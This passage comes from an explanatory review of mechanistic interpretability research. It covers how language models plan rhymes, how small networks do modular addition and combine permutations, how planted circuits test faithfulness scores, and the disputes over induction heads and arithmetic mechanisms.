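| The model looks for a rhyme only at the last word, without using the newline | Stays the same | Stay the same |

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) calls the effect on the ending forward planning and the effect on the words before it backward planning, and it requires both to count a model as planning. Claude seems to do both in the published examples. The "rabbit" features promoted the word "like", which prepares for a comparison, and the comparison disappeared when the line ended in "habit". But the 70% figure covers only endings. The researchers also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, either because their method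 missed some or because Claude does not always plan.

#### Where other models keep the rhyme

Later studies looked for the same thing in models whose weights are public. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the coming rhyme from the activation at the newline. The probes succeeded in the largest models of three families, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B. Ma and Rui then replaced the whole activation at the newline with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. Up to 63% of Gemma's lines then ended in the new rhyme (95% confidence interval 48 to 78%), but almost none of Qwen's or Llama's did.

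In those two models, replacing the activation at the last word of the first line worked at every layer. They evidently get the rhyme from that word and make little use of the copy at the newline. In Gemma, the influence moved from the last word to the newline around layer 30. Five attention heads carried most of it, although patching any one of them alone had no measurable effect. These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, so the 63% is rough, but the contrast between the models is too large to be explained by the small sample. The contrast shows where each model keeps the rhyme, but not whether Gemma writes toward it, because Ma and Rui counted only how the lines ended.

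Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) concluded more broadly in *What's the plan?* that planning is "a universal mechanism". They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model by calculating the average difference in activation between lines that end in one rhyme and lines that end in another, then adding it to the activation at a single token. In most of the models, steering at the last word of the first line produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed correctly without steering. Only Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B responded strongly to steering at the newline, which agrees with the patching results for Gemma 3.

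Steering the last word of the first line is a poor test of planning, though, because it comes close to changing the word itself. A model that computes its rhyme only at the end of the second line would attend to the altered word and rhyme with it.

Their other test is more relevant. They took second lines that the models had written, removed the final word, and had the model complete each line without the first line. If the earlier words had prepared for the rhyme, the model should still often produce a word with the same ending. This happened more often than chance in all 23 models, and about as often for steered lines as for ordinary ones. So the wording adapts to the rhyme, but perhaps only shortly before the end. In one example, Gemma 2 9B changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", where "in a golden" is enough to make "light" easy to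 guess.

Hanna and Ameisen used a stricter comparison on Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They changed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line, and the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. They then cut the last word from lines written with and without this change and had the steered model complete both. If the model had written toward the new rhyme, it should have found that rhyme more easily in the line written for it, but it found the rhyme about equally often in both.

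The circuits they traced suggest why. Near the end of the second line, features that detect the approaching line ending make the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. This is the second hypothesis in the table, in which the ending is stored but used late. The two studies cover some of the same models and seem to disagree about backward planning, but they set different standards. A slight change in wording could beat chance and still make no visible difference when the comparison is with a line written for another rhyme.

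#### Planning over shorter distances

The same Qwen3 models plan one word ahead in simpler cases. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose between "a" and "an" before it outputs "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen found features for "accountant" active at this point, and suppressing them made "an" less likely. Suppressing random features only occasionally hurt performance. Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" reliably, but strengthening the same features in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models often corrected their mistakes. Maar and colleagues likewise changed the article in all 23 models they studied by steering toward a different noun.

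One model can also plan in some tasks and improvise in others. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to Gemma 2 2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for a feature that promotes a later word. Suppressing the feature had to remove that word from the text and change both the next word and at least one word in between. They found no such feature. The features for "habit" mattered only when the model was about to write it.

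The researchers then examined 60 short programming problems that the model had solved. The model met their criteria for planning in 13 and for improvisation in 11, and they could not classify the other 36. In one planned solution, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. It put a comma after the name of the list because it was going to add a sorting rule containing the number 1. When the researchers suppressed the features for "1", it closed the bracket instead, and the program failed.

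These criteria are better at showing that a model plans than at showing that it doesn't. They cover only plans for a specific word, so a model that had planned a sound rather than a word could fail them, and the circuit for "habit" did contain features for sounds. They also miss any plan that doesn't affect the next token. Strong suppression sometimes turned the output into nonsense, which the researchers rightly did not count as evidence either way.

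The experiments support the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans across a whole line, at least for some poems, and that many smaller models plan across a word or a short phrase. They don't support the claim that every model that can rhyme chooses its rhyme word before it starts the line.

### When the true mechanism is not on the list

Like a likelihood ratio, a conflict experiment compares only the hypotheses someone has thought of. Sun and Toneva describe how candidate algorithms are proposed as highly ad hoc, and for a complicated task it may be hard to think of even one plausible candidate. The hypothesis that beats its rivals can then still be a poor one.

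In the lists of people and items, the answers that fitted no hypothesis showed that position was imprecise. Interchange intervention accuracy would have hidden this, because it counts every wrong prediction the same way, whether the model gave its original answer, the answer a rival hypothesis predicted, or one that no hypothesis predicted. It is better to report each kind of outcome separately.

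There is no such warning when the missing mechanism predicts the same output as a listed one. Copying the finished answer would have produced "pie", just as the pointer did. In the couplets, a stored ending that the model uses late produces the same new rhyme as a plan would. Only a further experiment designed to test for that rival could tell the two mechanisms apart.

### When the researcher swaps the wrong activation

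If a researcher patches the wrong place, the model usually keeps its original answer, and a correct hypothesis looks false. In the small network that computes "p and q", a correct hypothesis can look false even when the researcher has found the right two neurons. Similarly, a researcher who patched the five heads in Gemma 3 27B one at a time would have concluded that none of them passes on the rhyme.

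A failed swap is therefore weak evidence unless the researcher can also show that a swap works elsewhere. Ma and Rui showed this in Qwen and Llama, where patching the newline had almost no effect but the same kind of patch at the last word of the first line redirected the rhyme. This makes it much more likely that the newline doesn't matter in those models, rather than that the method fails on them.

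A swap in the wrong place can also change the output without distinguishing the hypotheses. In the list task, a patch made one layer too late copies an answer that the model has already found, so all three hypotheses predict the same output. Gur-Arieh and coauthors avoided this by choosing, for each model, the last layer at which copying the activation did not yet copy the answer.

### When the outcome is a mixture

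A hypothesis that predicts 60% of the outputs may describe the whole mechanism for 60% of the inputs, or it may describe a mechanism that competes with another on every input and determines the output 60% of the time. The average doesn't distinguish between these cases, but sorting the results by some property of the input sometimes does, as when the positional hypothesis predicted the outputs at both ends of a list but failed in the middle.

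*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes joining several simple causal models when no single one is accurate enough, and the combined model of list retrieval follows this approach. The combined model's predictions can also be tested in detail, because the scores the language model gives to each item show how the mechanisms interact. For example, the associated word had more influence when it pointed near the copied position and less when it pointed near the word that the pointer led to. A sum of three fixed terms omits such interactions, which is one reason to treat it as an approximation.

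A mixture with more adjustable parts fits more easily, so it needs testing under conditions that weren't used to fit it. Gur-Arieh and coauthors inserted neutral sentences between the clauses to see whether the same mixture would appear in longer texts. In Gemma 2 2B, it stayed much the same as the text grew to about ten times its original length. With still more filler, the associated word lost influence and the model relied more on position, even though its information about position was becoming less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the model had almost no usable information about position in the first half of the list, except for the first clause.

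## Evidence from small networks whose algorithm can be worked out

Researchers can rarely check the conclusion of a conflict experiment on a language model against a known answer. Small networks trained on a mathematical task are easier to check because they may have only a few hundred neurons, researchers can run them on every possible input, and mathematicians already understand the task. Disputes about mechanisms should therefore be easiest to settle in these networks, but in two well-known cases, careful researchers studied very similar networks and disagreed about how they worked.

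### Adding angles

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network memorized these pairs first and only much later began to get the others right. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy grokking.

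According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network places each number on a circle and adds the angles.

1. It represents a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b in the same way. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is called the frequency.
2. It combines them with the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar one for the sine.
3. It gives each possible answer c a logit proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is right.
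4. It adds up these logits over several frequencies.

A 12-hour clock shows why one frequency is not enough. At frequency 1, each hour spans 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. The table gives the scores of some possible answers to 10 + 3.

| Answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
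| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer leads its closest rival by only 0.13. Adding frequency 5 increases the lead to 1.

The trained network used five frequencies, and cosines at those frequencies explained 95% of the variance in its logits. Most neurons responded to a single frequency. Removing any of the five from the logits greatly increased the loss, a measure of error that is low when the network gives the right answer a high probability. Removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. These results leave little doubt that the network works with these five frequencies. They provide less evidence about how it carries out step 2, which requires multiplying a value that depends on a by a value that depends on b.

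### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. In another, they fixed the attention weights at the same value for every token, so attention could add the vectors for a and b but not multiply them. The second network still learned the task, and they proposed that it used a different method.

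They call the method of Nanda and colleagues the clock. In the other method, the pizza, the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the center, so the network can find the answer by working out which line, or slice, the midpoint is on. The midpoint is close to the center when a and b are nearly opposite each other, which makes the answer harder to read. For a single frequency, the two methods give these logits:

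clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

On the 12-hour clock, 7 + 6 and 10 + 3 both equal 1. The clock method gives the right answer the same logit in both cases. The pizza method multiplies that logit by a factor that is 0.97 for 7 + 6 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3. The factor is zero for 1 + 7, so the network must use other frequencies to get the answer.

The methods should therefore produce different patterns, which the researchers measured with two metrics. Distance irrelevance runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the right answer's logit depends little on a − b. Gradient symmetricity is high when small changes to the vectors for a and b affect the logits in the same way, as they should in the pizza method.

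| Measurement | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

When the researchers kept only one circle, the network with fixed attention failed completely at particular values of a − b, as the pizza method predicts. The other network's accuracy did not depend on a − b.

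On the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits from each of the three main circles, but the clock formula still explained 75%. Someone who had considered only the clock explanation might have accepted it and attributed the remaining variance to noise.

Zhong and colleagues then gradually varied the strength of attention. Networks with weak attention mostly used the pizza method and those with strong attention mostly used the clock method, while some seemed to combine the two. These methods don't account for every network, since only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6 to 12% of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles.

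### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one strategy. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us recover a number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and 13. Each remainder leaves a set of candidates, and only one number is in both sets. For example, if the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10.

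On this account, each frequency in the network acts like a remainder. The neurons at each frequency respond to a set of possible answers, and only the right answer is in every set. The sets cannot be exact, because a prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller factors, so a neuron responds strongly to some numbers and more weakly to those near them on its circle.

They also prove how many frequencies are enough. If a network picks m frequencies at random, the right answer beats every other by more than a fraction δ of the highest possible logit, with probability at least ρ, whenever

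m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For a lead of a tenth with 90% probability, six frequencies are enough when n is 113, and eight when n is ten times as large. Nanda and colleagues had found five. In the networks that McCracken and colleagues trained, the number of frequencies did grow roughly as the logarithm of n.

This does not contradict Zhong and colleagues. McCracken and colleagues describe a general template and say that quite different clock or pizza circuits could implement it, much as one search procedure can run on different data structures. They explain what the frequencies are for but not how a network combines a and b.

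Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock does not occur in practice. They looked at the total input to each neuron in the first MLP layer. In nearly all cases it had the form

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

If φ₁ and φ₂ are equal in every neuron of a given frequency, the neurons together receive only the sum of the two points on the circle, which is the midpoint in the pizza algorithm. If φ₁ and φ₂ are unrelated, the neurons receive both points separately. The neurons don't receive the clock algorithm's already computed sum of angles in either case.

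The researchers reanalyzed two of Zhong and colleagues' networks, one of each kind, and found the midpoint pattern in both. In hundreds of new networks, the two phases were usually close to equal whether attention was fixed or ordinary. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports a related pattern in a network that adds modulo 23, where each neuron's output phase is twice its input phase.

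This is strong evidence against a version of the clock in which attention finishes the addition before the MLP begins. It is much weaker evidence against what Nanda and colleagues claimed, because they said that attention and the MLP both contribute to the addition, and they found the sums of angles in the neurons' outputs. A neuron could receive something close to the midpoint and still help produce the sum.

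The two kinds of network also still differ. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated both of Zhong and colleagues' measurements, they found a distance of 0.78 between the kinds on gradient symmetricity. Their table lists this as a very strong difference, although they concluded that the kinds are very close on every metric. Other pairs of designs were 0.97 to 1.35 apart. They also found that a few neurons already received a term that depended on a + b, but only in networks with ordinary attention. So attention seems to do a little of the multiplication, and the MLP most of it.

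An interchange intervention could measure how much of the addition attention does before the MLP. On the 12-hour clock, the experimenter would copy the vector that attention passes to the MLP from a run on 7 + 6 into a run on 10 + 3. If attention has already finished the addition, nothing should change, because the sums are equal. If attention passes on only the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the clock, the correct answer's logit should rise.

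Algorithms can also look more different than they are because of the mathematics researchers use to describe them. Networks that multiply modulo a prime had seemed to use nearly all frequencies and no clear method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the pattern becomes simple if researchers order the numbers as powers of a suitable base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, or 5. Multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents, and the network does this with the same kind of circular method that networks use for addition.

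### Combining permutations

A similar dispute concerns permutations, or reorderings, of five objects. There are 120, and doing two in a row always gives one of the 120. Mathematicians call a set with such a rule a group if each member can be undone. Numbers under modular addition also form a group.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with 128 neurons to combine any two permutations. They explained the networks in terms of representations. A representation assigns each permutation a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. The simplest nontrivial one assigns +1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. Another, called the standard representation, uses 4 × 4 matrices.

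On this explanation, the network looks up the matrices for permutations a and b and multiplies them to get the matrix for their combination, ab. For each possible answer c, it then multiplies this matrix by the one that undoes c and adds up the entries on the diagonal. This sum, the trace, is largest when c is right. The method Nanda and colleagues described for modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

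The evidence looked strong. Traces from the two representations just described explained 85% of the variance in the logits, and replacing the logits with this approximation reduced the loss by 70%. The two representations also accounted for nearly all of the network's input vectors. Removing the directions that correspond to the standard matrix of ab made the network do worse than random guessing.

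Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup exactly in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. Their explanation uses subgroups, which are smaller groups inside a group. For example, the permutations that leave object 5 in fifth place form a subgroup, because combining any two also leaves it there. Applying the same further permutation after each member of a subgroup gives a coset, such as all the permutations that put object 5 in first place.

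They found that a typical neuron adds a number that depends on the first permutation's coset to a number that depends on the second's. In one example, each number is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. The two numbers sum to zero exactly when the combined permutation puts a particular object in a particular place, so if the neuron is active, the network can rule out that placement. There are 25 pairings of object and place, and enough of these neurons together identify the answer.

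### Why fit and ablation did not settle it

Both explanations predict nearly the same logits. For the standard representation, the trace equals the number of places where ab and c agree, minus 1. Suppose ab gives the order 4, 1, 2, 3, 5 and c gives 4, 1, 2, 5, 3. They agree in three places, so the trace is 2. The right answer agrees with ab in all five places, so its trace is 4. The number of these cosets that two permutations share also equals the number of places where they agree. A network that counts shared cosets would therefore rank the answers in the same order as one that multiplies matrices.

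Ablation has the same problem. The directions for the standard representation also carry information about which object is in which place, so removing them should ruin the network's performance under either explanation. Chughtai and colleagues had also recovered the matrices from the neurons almost perfectly. But they first projected the activations onto the space of functions spanned by the matrix entries, and a network based on cosets would have activity in that space too. As with a probe, finding the matrices there does not show that the network multiplied them.

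Stander and colleagues therefore looked for evidence that would favor one side.

| Evidence | Matrix multiplication | Cosets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logits follow the trace | Predicted | Predicted |
| Ablating the standard representation ruins the network | Predicted | Predicted |
| Reversing the sign of one input gives 0% accuracy, of both inputs 100% | Predicted | Predicted |
| Each neuron's input takes a few values, one per coset | Not predicted | Predicted |
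| Making negative neuron activity positive lowers the loss | Not predicted | Predicted |

They presented the sign reversals as support for cosets, but this intervention does not distinguish cosets from matrix multiplication. If the network multiplied matrices, reversing both signs would also leave the product unchanged, and reversing one would turn the best answer into the worst.

The last two rows are more informative. In 228 networks, more than 99% of neurons had inputs that varied less within the cosets of some subgroup. These neurons normally output zero when their total input is negative, which discards part of the signal that a placement is impossible. When the researchers made the neurons output the absolute value instead, the average loss fell from about 2 in a million to 4 in ten trillion. Cosets explain this very well. The matrix explanation neither predicts it nor clearly rules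 it out, because it includes little detail about how neurons carry out the multiplication.

The two teams used the same task and design but disagreed about what they saw, so this dispute cannot be resolved as Gould resolved the conflicting results on bees, by finding a difference in training.

### Proofs about accuracy

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that neither explanation fully accounts for the networks' behavior. Their account keeps the representations but adds structure that both earlier teams overlooked. To compare the explanations, they turned each into a mathematical proof that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy.

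Modular addition shows how such a proof can work. Running Nanda and colleagues' network on all 12,769 inputs establishes its accuracy without any understanding of how it works. If the logits followed the clock formula exactly, they would depend only on a + b − c, and checking its 113 possible values would cover every input. The real weights deviate from the formula, so the proof must also put an upper bound on the resulting error in the logits. Suppose, with invented figures, that the formula gives the right answer a lead of at least 0.8 and that no logit is off by more than 0.3. The right answer then still leads by at least 0.2 on every input. If the logits could be off by 0.5, the proof could not guarantee that the right answer leads.

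A good explanation should therefore lead to a short proof that guarantees high accuracy. If an explanation misses something important, the proof has to check more cases or allow for larger errors. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues report that their account leads to shorter proofs and tighter guarantees than the earlier accounts.

This test avoids some weaknesses of faithfulness scores. It covers every input, and nobody has to choose what replaces an ablated part. It also penalizes a formula that fits well on average but badly on some inputs, as the clock formula did on the pizza network. But it measures how much an explanation helps to verify the model's accuracy, which is not quite the same as whether the explanation is true. The result also depends on how well someone has turned each explanation into a proof, so a rival may score badly only because its proof is clumsy.

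McCracken and colleagues treat the coset results as refuting the matrix explanation, and cite them to support their claim that networks use similar structures for all groups. That support is weaker than it seems if both earlier explanations are incomplete. They acknowledge that they have not tested the groups that are more complicated than modular addition but simpler than permutations.

### Networks with a planted circuit

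Because trained networks always leave some doubt about which explanation is right, another approach is to start with a known algorithm and build it into a network. The program Tracr does this by translating a short piece of code into the weights of a transformer. The benchmark InterpBench instead trains networks to carry out a task with a chosen circuit, so their weights look more like those of ordinary networks. Sun and Toneva used both ideas to make the networks on which they tested their score for equivalent algorithms.

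A search method can recover the planted circuit only if its score ranks that circuit above the alternatives. Geng and colleagues tested the score separately from the search on ten InterpBench networks, whose planted circuits had between 72 and 587 connections. They made rivals of the same size by replacing between one component and three quarters of the planted circuit with other parts of the network. They then counted how often a rival got a better faithfulness score than the planted circuit.

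| What replaces signals from outside the circuit | Wrong choices, median network | Wrong choices, worst network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Values from other prompts | 2% | 9% |
| Average values | 1% | 16% |
| Zeros | 25% | 77% |

Wrong choices hardly mattered when the replacement values came from other prompts, because the preferred circuit matched at most about a third of a percentage point fewer answers on average. When the replacement values were zeros, the score for one network favored the wrong circuit 72% of the time, and that circuit matched 61 percentage points fewer answers on average. The context distortion that affects scores in language models therefore also occurs in networks where the right circuit is known.

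A score can rank the planted circuit above its rivals and still mislead a search for it, because a method that improves its candidate step by step has to compare many pairs of altered circuits before it reaches the planted one. In one network, the score never ranked a rival above the planted circuit. But when both circuits were altered, it ranked 4.5% of pairs wrongly even with values from other prompts, and in those pairs the circuit with the better score matched 12 percentage points fewer answers on average than the other.

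Even the planted circuit can be ambiguous. InterpBench specifies which parts belong to it, while most search methods look for connections. Geng and colleagues found that copying the listed connections could leave out some of what the parts contribute, so they kept every outgoing connection from each part and checked that the outputs stayed the same. Scoring a method against the original list could penalize it for finding connections that the network uses.

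Planted circuits also favor the kind of explanation their designers had in mind. They can show that a method fails to find a simple program in a network known to contain one. But a method's success on planted circuits is weaker evidence that it will work on a language model, because training may have produced nothing like a short program there.

### What carries over to large models

Of the findings from small networks, the failures are the most likely to hold for large models. If fit and ablation cannot separate two explanations of a 128-neuron network, there is no reason to expect them to do so in a network with billions of parameters. Stander and colleagues could examine every possible input and use well-developed mathematics, and they still found the work difficult. Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took much manual effort, and that larger models use many circuits for harder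 tasks.

The algorithms found in small networks carry over only in part to large language models. Llama 3.1 8B uses periodic patterns when it adds, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that it uses ordinary base-10 addition even for times of day. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) notes that this is surprising because language models are known to represent the months on a circle with 12 positions. Someone who had studied only small networks would probably have expected Llama to find the month six months after August by moving around that circle.

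## Disputes over how language models do particular tasks

Researchers have had similar disputes about large language models, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. Three well-studied disputes are about how models learn a task from examples, add numbers, and recall facts. In each, both sides had experimental support, often from the same models.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", it should continue with "small". Researchers call this in-context learning and have attributed it to two kinds of attention head.

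When a token occurs again, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and makes that token more likely to come next. If a story has already mentioned "Ms. Okafor", an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely after the next "Ms." *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that these heads are the main source of in-context learning. Important early evidence came from tiny transformers with one to three layers of attention and no MLPs. Induction heads formed during training just as the models became better at using context, and ablating the heads reduced this ability.

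In 2023, Todd and colleagues, and independently Hendel and colleagues, described heads that seem to encode the task itself, such as "give the opposite". The combined output of these heads is called a function vector. Adding it to a model's activations can make the model do the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, looked for both kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find induction heads, they showed each model 50 random tokens twice. They then measured how much attention each head gave, during the repeat, to the token that had come next the first time. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples, which made the examples useless, and calculated

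score = P(right answer with the head's output replaced) − P(right answer without the replacement)

The replacement was the head's average output on prompts with correct examples. A high score means that the head can carry the task from those prompts into one without correct examples.

The top 2% of heads on the two measures were mostly different. Seven models had no overlap, and the others had 5 to 15%. But the scores were correlated. In most models, the top heads on one measure ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other. Earlier studies had found that ablating induction heads lowered accuracy on tasks with examples. This result fits both explanations, because the ablation also removed some heads that encode the task.

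The timing also fits both explanations. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept rising while the function-vector heads formed.

To separate the explanations, Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. They used mean ablation and measured accuracy on 19 tasks not used to find the heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads reduced it far more. The gap grew with model size, and in the smallest model removing either kind had about the same effect.

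Sparing the top 2% doesn't remove all the overlap, so many of the ablated function-vector heads probably still do some induction. But this overlap can't explain the whole result, because if induction were what mattered, removing the strongest induction heads should have hurt most. A more serious concern is that the function-vector heads, which were intact when the researchers removed the induction heads, may have made up for the loss, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small.

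#### A different measure reverses the ranking

The original case for induction heads rested on a different measure of in-context learning, which Yin and Steinhardt call the token-loss difference:

token-loss difference = loss at the 50th token of a text − loss at the 500th token

This measure is large when a model predicts much better after reading more of the text. Here the ranking reversed. In models above about 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads had a larger effect than ablating function-vector heads, although the gap shrank as models grew.

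The two measures probably test different abilities. Much of the disagreement came from calling both abilities in-context learning. Copying helps predict ordinary text, which repeats names and phrases but seldom contains ten solved examples of one task. In the prompt about opposites, the answer "small" doesn't appear earlier, so a head that only copies can't produce it.

The token-loss difference can also rise when a model gets worse. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reports that ablating most of the other attention heads seemed to increase this difference. In a made-up example, the loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.5 at the 500th, a difference of 0.5. If an ablation raises these losses to 3.8 and 2.9, the difference grows to 0.9 even though the model now predicts both tokens less well. When ordinary prediction fails, the context can help with more tokens.

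#### Heads that change roles

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, and these scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

Induction may help some heads learn a more useful mechanism, which then replaces it. Another possibility is that these heads keep doing induction as part of a broader function, and their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt lean toward the first explanation because removing function-vector heads outside the top 2% for induction greatly reduced the model's performance. But such heads can still have fairly high induction scores, which weakens this evidence. The first explanation also doesn't account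 for the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores.

A better test would be to remove induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still develop. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) instead compares models trained on four different mixes of data. For each model, it measures the damage from ablating the most induction-like heads against that from ablating random heads. As the title suggests, finding induction-like heads in a model does not establish that the model depends on them.

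Researchers agree that induction heads exist, and Barez and colleagues still use them as a recurring case study in their 2026 survey. The claim that these heads drive learning from examples now looks wrong for models of a few billion parameters, but extending that conclusion to today's much larger models means extrapolating a trend.

### Adding two numbers

The small networks that add on a circle raised the question of whether language models do the same. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that three of them do, namely GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. On their account, a model describes each number a by nine values:

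a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first value places the number on a line and the rest place it on four circles. On the circle with period 10, for example, 7, 17 and 27 share a position. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the pattern a generalized helix. They propose that the model uses the clock algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described to rotate the patterns for a and b into the pattern for a + b.

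Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had concluded that models use no such algorithm and instead rely on "a bag of heuristics", a large collection of partial rules, each in its own neuron. Given "226 − 68 =", one neuron in Llama 3 8B activates because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it makes all the numbers in that range slightly more likely. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as whether the first number is even. No single rule gives the answer, but together the rules favor 158.

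#### Evidence for the helix and for the rules

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching activations in GPT-J. They gave the model a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activation at that number with a version rebuilt from the nine values for the right number, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. At the best layer it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they patched in the actual activation. A standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no causal effect, which is good evidence that the helix doesn't fit merely because it is flexible enough to fit anything.

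Patching in the pattern for a + b at the end of the prompt also worked well. GPT-J seems to build this pattern in the MLPs of layers 14 to 18 and turn it into an answer in later layers. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model combines a and b using the same trigonometric identity as the clock algorithm, but acknowledge that they couldn't isolate this operation. So their evidence about how the models represent numbers is much stronger than their evidence that they use the clock algorithm.

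Nikankin and colleagues began with the neurons in four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which Kantamneni and Tegmark also studied. In Llama 3 8B, keeping the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers was enough to reproduce most of the model's behavior on correct answers. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to at least one rule from a list the researchers had drawn up.

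They then used the rules to predict which problems an ablation would affect most. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy less on other problems. They also used only a problem's numbers and answer to pick out the neurons that should matter for it. Removing those neurons reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons for rules that didn't apply. The rules therefore predict how ablations affect the model, though the researchers acknowledge that the list reflects patterns people find easy to recognize.

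#### The same neurons under two descriptions

Much of this evidence fits both explanations, because a neuron whose input is a wave can also be described by a rule. Suppose a neuron's input is cos(2π(a + b − 2)/10). The input equals 1 when the answer, a + b, ends in 2, about 0.81 when it ends in 1 or 3, and at most 0.31 otherwise. If the neuron becomes active only when its input is above 0.5, one researcher can describe it as part of a circle with period 10, and another as the rule "the answer ends in 1, 2 or 3".

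Some rules are harder to translate into waves. A wave with period 100 that is high between 150 and 180 is also high between 250 and 280, so a neuron that responds only to the lower range must also get information from another source, such as the line in the helix. Nikankin and colleagues regard the waves as only part of the mechanism.

A collection of rules would only need each neuron to make certain answers more likely, but neurons that compute positions on circles should also have outputs that fit together geometrically. *Arithmetic in the Wild* tests this in Llama 3.1 8B. It identifies 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons, writing to the directions that encode the sum. Zeroing them cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in the layer left it at 86%.

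The 28 neurons divide into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. For 18 + 4, the outputs of the period-10 neurons add up to an arrow pointing at 2, the last digit of 22. Each neuron alone looks like a rule, but together the neurons in a group compute a position on a circle. The period-2 group has two neurons, which respond to odd and even answers. Removing both made neighboring answers of the wrong parity more likely, as either explanation would predict.

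Llama also uses this mechanism outside ordinary sums. When the researchers copied the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", the 14th month counting from January. They also copied activations in the other direction, from questions about months that Llama had answered wrongly. In 63% of these cases the activations contained the correct sum, so the mistake must have come later, when the model turned the sum into a month. Rules memorized for one prompt format would be unlikely to transfer like this. The transfers show that later layers can use the sum, but not how the model computed it.

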